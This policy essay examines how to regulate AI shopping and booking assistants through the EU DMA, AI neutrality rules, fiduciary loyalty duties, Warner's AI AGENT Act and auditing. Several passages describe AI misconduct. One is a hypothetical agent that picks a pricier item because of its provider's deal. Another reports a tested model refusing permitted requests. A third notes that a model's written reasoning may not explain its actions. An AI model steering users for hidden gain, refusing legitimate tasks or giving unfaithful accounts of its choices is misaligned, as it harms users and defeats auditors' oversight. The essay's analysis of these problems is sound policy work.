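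If the company that controls a phone's operating system shuts out rival assistants, the DMA already applies, because the Commission has designated Android and Apple's iOS. The Android decision rests on that designation. If an assistant steers its own users, the ranking rule applies only once the Commission has designated the assistant. The Commission had designated none by its first review of the DMA in 2026, when it concluded that the law needed no amendment. Google's AI answers in its search engine are a partial exception because they belong to a designated service, and the Commission is checking whether they favour Google.

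ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that adding assistants to the DMA's list of regulated services would not address the main problem. Lawmakers wrote the DMA for companies that run a marketplace and also sell in it, and many of its duties exist to stop those companies from favouring their own products. Those duties would do little to constrain a new assistant provider that became a gateway to many of Europe's shops but owned none of them.

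Commissions are the hardest case for gatekeeper status. Suppose OpenAI took a 15% commission from one hotel chain and 5% from another, and ChatGPT recommended the first chain more often. OpenAI owns neither chain, so it wouldn't be favouring its own services. The DMA also requires ranking conditions to be fair and non-discriminatory, which might cover this, but OpenAI could reply that every hotel was free to pay 15%. ICLE concludes that AI needs a separate competition framework but doesn't draft one.

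### Equal treatment for businesses that build on a model

Perplexity's assistant and thousands of smaller products run on models from companies that may also compete with them. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from Vanderbilt University, would have US law limit what those companies can do to their customers. It is based on net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company may not, for example, slow down Netflix to help its own video service.

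Under their draft statute, a model provider could not unreasonably discriminate between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, access or quality. It could still charge more for faster service, refuse to serve sanctioned companies, and deny service to prevent fraud and security threats. It could not charge customers for switching to another model, reserve scarce computing power for companies it had invested in, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

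Ramzanali and Rajan test the idea on Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off access to some Claude models, and some frustrated users left for competing tools. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also said it was prioritizing lasting partnerships because its capacity was limited. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic stood to gain from Windsurf's trouble because it had its own programming tool, Claude Code.

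Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented this. It might have, but Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join its main competitor is not "similarly situated" to the others. If a court agreed, the rule would have failed in the case that inspired it. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to keep selling scarce capacity to OpenAI.

Later events favour some kind of rule. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, so Anthropic had cut off a customer over a sale that never took place. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another company, Cognition, bought the rest. But Windsurf survived, and by late 2025 it offered more than 20 models, including Claude. A required notice period of, say, six months would have solved most of its problem without forcing two competitors to do business indefinitely.

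Requiring a provider to charge its own tools and independent ones the same price also protects customers less than it appears to. Suppose a provider charges $15 a month per user for access to its model, which costs it $6 to run, and any programming tool has another $4 in costs. If the provider sells its own tool for $16, an independent tool has to match that price and loses $3 a user, while the provider makes $6. The provider can still satisfy the rule by charging its own tool $15 on paper, because the money never leaves the company. It would have made $9 by selling access to the independent tool, so it would set such a low price only to drive rivals out. A regulator would need to see the provider's internal costs to detect this.

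The draft is also too broad. It defines a foundation model loosely enough to include an ordinary spam filter, and it sets no minimum company size, so a three-person start-up would have the same duties as Google.

Neutrality makes more sense for models than for the shops and hotels an assistant chooses between. A broadband company should deliver every video equally well, but users want an assistant to favor a clean hotel over a filthy one. For sellers, the useful test is whether the assistant made its choice for an improper reason. What counts as improper depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve.

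### Loyalty to the user

Under the law of agency, someone hired to buy a house or negotiate a contract is a *fiduciary*, who must put the client's interest ahead of their own. In a case the UK Supreme Court decided in 2014, an agent had negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors and had taken €10 million from the seller without the investors' informed consent. The court held that the money belonged to the investors, who didn't have to prove that they had overpaid for the hotel.

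Sally Hubbard of the Open Markets Institute recommends giving ordinary users data protections modelled on those that companies already get when they buy AI agents. She also wants AI agents that do a human agent's job to have the same duties as a human agent. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, argue for such duties using the example of a travel assistant, which would have to find the cheapest flight that met the traveller's needs, whatever an airline had paid its provider. They also cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors that shoppers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend about 35% more. This shows that investors want to hear about higher spending, but it doesn't show that Sparky causes it, because people with long shopping lists may simply be more likely to ask for help.

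The law of agency probably doesn't cover assistants. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, explain that the law treats software as a tool, which can't owe anybody a duty. The provider can owe one, but agency requires the client to control the agent directly, and users have little control over OpenAI or Google. They therefore call for a statute. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks existing law could go further, depending on how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself, and how much people rely on it. On that view, marketing an app as "your personal buyer, always on your side" would carry a legal risk that offering a plain search box wouldn't.

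*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty. The terms mostly left users with the risk of relying on an answer, and paying for a better plan didn't generally change that. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept limited duties of this kind, because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal protection for their clients' secrets. Such duties are therefore commercially possible when customers can insist on them. Law firms can do so because they can take their business elsewhere over a contract clause, whereas a consumer who wants help with a grocery order won't read the contract.

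Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes an option between full loyalty and none, in which the provider acts as a contractor with a defined list of duties. When the assistant books a hotel, for example, the provider might promise to take no commissions and to keep within a spending limit, but not to find the best hotel.

### The American bill

A US Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would combine a duty of loyalty with a right of access. Senator Warner published a draft in June and introduced the bill on July 21. It then went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

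Under the June draft, online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to give users' agents access through a dedicated interface. Any fees or usage limits would have to be proportionate to the platform's costs and risks. A platform could refuse an agent for poor security, but it would have to explain why, and the provider could appeal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In return, providers would have to register with the FTC and accept duties that no contract or consent box could remove. An agent would have to act with reasonable care, follow its user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep her data out of advertising. The FTC could remove a disloyal provider from the register, ending its right of access. Losing access might worry a provider more than a fine, although fines could also be large because each affected user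 would count as a separate violation.

The loyalty clause bars conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but the draft defines a custodial user agent as software, and the benefit goes to the company that runs it. A court would probably read the clause to cover the company, but a bill about hidden interests should name the party that has them. The words "to the detriment of the user" are a bigger problem. A provider could take a secret commission on a good booking and argue that nobody was worse off. The draft contains no separate duty to disclose the payment, which leaves users with less protection than the investors had in the Monte Carlo case.

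Warner's duties could also make free assistants harder to fund. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. People who can't afford a subscription might then get a worse assistant or none. Genasci Smith and her colleagues propose a narrower duty, at least at first. It would begin in health care and finance, where professionals already owe loyalty to patients and clients, and cover only the task the user had delegated. For a few serious actions, such as moving someone's savings, the provider would also need the user's consent each time.

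### When no option is clearly best

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a clear example of disloyalty. A user asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and $425 but buys the $450 one because its provider has a deal with the seller. Anyone who saw both offers would know something was wrong.

Hotel bookings are harder to judge. One room costs €120 and is next to the station, while another costs €105, has better reviews and is 20 minutes away by tram. If the assistant books the €120 room, it may have guessed that the traveller hates trams, or its provider may be getting a commission. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone could easily distinguish a plausible but mistaken guess about a person's preferences from self-preferencing. The traveller herself may not know which room she would have chosen.

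Under the law of agency, an undisclosed commission is a breach, so an investigator who finds one doesn't have to decide which hotel was best for the user. This rule is much easier to enforce than a duty to make the best choice. Its weakness is that influence doesn't always come as a payment for one booking. For example, a hotel chain might buy $50 million of cloud services from an assistant's owner under a contract that doesn't mention recommendations.

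An auditor can detect bias by analysing thousands of bookings, even though no single booking reveals it. Suppose a chain gets 50% of the bookings in a set of test requests, and an auditor wants to know whether a new deal has raised that to 55%. The auditor would need about 1,600 requests from before the deal and 1,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A regulator could send that many in an afternoon, but a traveller who takes two trips a year couldn't. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't want to leave enforcement to private lawsuits for this reason, and because each person's loss would usually be too small to sue over.

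Even a clear change might have an innocent cause. If the deal also connected the chain's booking system to the assistant, the assistant could see which rooms were free, a good reason to prefer the chain. To rule this out, the auditor would have to repeat the requests with the connection in place and every sign of the payment removed.

A simpler rule would ban commissions. The UK banned them for financial advisers from the end of 2012, so advisers had to charge clients openly instead of taking money from the funds they recommended. Clients then knew who was paying for the advice, but a later official review found that people with modest savings often couldn't get affordable advice. Banning commissions for assistants might likewise leave some people without an affordable one.

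Owens and Law expect AI companies to object that loyalty is too complex to guarantee. They answer that this would be a reason not to release the agents, rather than a reason not to regulate them. Their answer goes too far if loyalty means always making the right choice, which human travel agents can't guarantee either. But it is fair when applied to commissions, because a company knows who pays it even if it doesn't understand why its model prefers one hotel.

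### What to disclose, record and test

Telling users about a payment is the mildest duty, and some laws already require it. The FTC's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosure of connections that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation. EU consumer law prohibits search results that hide paid placement. Neither rule works well when an agent acts alone and the user sees only a receipt. Labels also did little to protect readers in the e-book experiment, so disclosure may be more useful to auditors than to shoppers.

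An auditor needs the right records. Under Warner's draft, agents would have to keep a real-time record of their actions and show it to the user on request. An entry such as "booked Hotel Arena, €120" would meet that requirement and reveal nothing about the room at €105. A more useful record would contain:

- the offers the assistant found, with their prices
- the questions it asked the user
- any payment or partnership between the provider and each seller
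- the model version and the provider's hidden instructions at the time.

The record should not rely on the assistant's own account of its reasons because, as Goodman notes, a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably explain what it did. With the four items above, an auditor could instead run the same choice many times with and without the payment and compare the results. The record would still omit offers the assistant never looked for, so a provider could comply fully while its assistant searched only the websites of the provider's partners. An auditor would therefore also have to search independently.

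Such a record describes somebody's life in detail. The draft lets users order their agent to delete entries, which protects their privacy but also destroys evidence. Auditors could avoid most of this conflict by using test accounts for invented people.

Testing for loyalty is at an early stage. Greenwood ran 47 scenarios on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, after giving it a contract that spelled out its duties. Only three scenarios tested whether a seller's payment influenced the model, and it passed all three. That is thin evidence, since a model swayed by such payments half the time would still pass all three tests one time in eight. It did worse on the broader question of whether it served the consumer well, failing seven of 40 scenarios. Greenwood found that it sometimes refused requests it was permitted to carry out, to avoid exceeding its authority. A test of loyalty therefore has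 to count needless refusals as failures too, so that doing nothing isn't the safest way to pass.

Who pays the auditor matters as much for assistants as for banks. Under Warner's draft, the FTC couldn't recognize a certification body that got most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. A certifier that got a third of its revenue from each of three big providers would pass that test but still have a strong financial incentive to please all three.

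Some harms would become known only if companies had to report them. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require providers to tell the FTC when an agent acts without permission or costs a user money. They also want each agent to carry verifiable credentials that show whose agent it is, which company runs it and what it may do. Agents now usually log in with the user's password, so a bank can't tell when an agent exceeds its instructions.

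### The French and British positions

The Autorité de la concurrence made six recommendations in July 2026, none proposing a new law. It wants public authorities to apply the existing rules fully, use guidance and other non-binding measures first, and leave any new regulation to the EU. It told competition authorities to closely watch big technology companies' investments in and partnerships with rival agent developers, whether people can in practice replace the assistant built into their phone or software, and the settings that determine which services an agent recommends.

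It gave unusual attention to the online marketplaces where developers obtain AI models, many of them run by cloud companies. It advised the Commission to consider adding these marketplaces to the DMA's list and, if it does, to make sure that developers get fair access and visibility there. The rest of its advice concerned portability between assistants, interoperability, technical standards that no dominant company controls, and better information for users, especially young ones. It also called for pilot projects in which government specialists examine how agents work, which would give regulators some of the skills that a duty of loyalty requires.

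Most of the companies and organizations that the authority consulted wanted stable rules too, because they expected the technology to change faster than new rules could be written. Many of them would have to obey those rules, so they are not neutral, but their point about timing is fair.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can write separate rules for each company that it gives "strategic market status", so it doesn't have to fit an assistant into an existing category. In October 2025 it gave Google that status in general search. The designation included Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. Later that month it designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, which lets it make rules about rival assistants on phones. To designate a company for an assistant, the CMA would have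 to look at least five years ahead and find that the company's market power was entrenched. This would be hard to forecast because assistants only began doing tasks such as booking tables a year or two ago.

British consumer law applies without such a forecast. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, has found gaps in how the law of England and Wales protects people who use AI assistants. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 is clearly weak here because its rules on the quality of digital products generally apply only when somebody has paid, so a subscriber can demand more from an assistant than someone on the free plan.

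### The case for waiting

The market leader is still changing. OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on access to AI models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% by 2025, when Anthropic had 40%, according to figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. Rules written around OpenAI's dominance in 2023 would have targeted the wrong company. ICLE adds that individual users gain little directly when more people use the same model, unlike on a social network, so the market may never settle on one winner. It also warns that early rules could discourage companies from trying different designs.

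Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short-lived leaders can do as much harm as a permanent one. Their argument is convincing about sellers, who have to pay whichever company their customers currently use, but weaker about users, since each change of leader presumably brought them a better product.

Early rules can also help the companies they were meant to restrain. If registration, audits and record-keeping cost €2 million a year, a provider with 100 million users pays two cents per user, while one with 100,000 users pays €20. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and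 Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

Lawmakers can limit this problem by exempting small companies, as the DMA's thresholds do. Warner's June draft instead defines a provider to include a person who runs an agent only for herself, so someone with OpenClaw on her laptop would have to register with the FTC before using the new interface to shop on Amazon.

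Waiting also has drawbacks. Even ICLE accepts that new gatekeepers could become hard to dislodge while regulators hesitate. The Commission's case over Google's Android contracts ended eight years after the fine, and the next scheduled review of the DMA is due in 2029. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare assistants with early smartphone apps, which could copy people's data quite freely for years. By the time Apple and Google limited app permissions, companies that harvested and sold such data were already in business.

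The case for waiting is much stronger for some duties than for others. Designating a provider as a gatekeeper requires predicting who will have lasting power, and the evidence for any such prediction is still poor. A ban on secret commissions requires no prediction, because a hidden kickback is wrong however many assistants there are. The ban would also be easier to introduce now, while providers earn most of their money from subscriptions and usage fees, than after a large company has come to depend on commissions and will fight to keep them.
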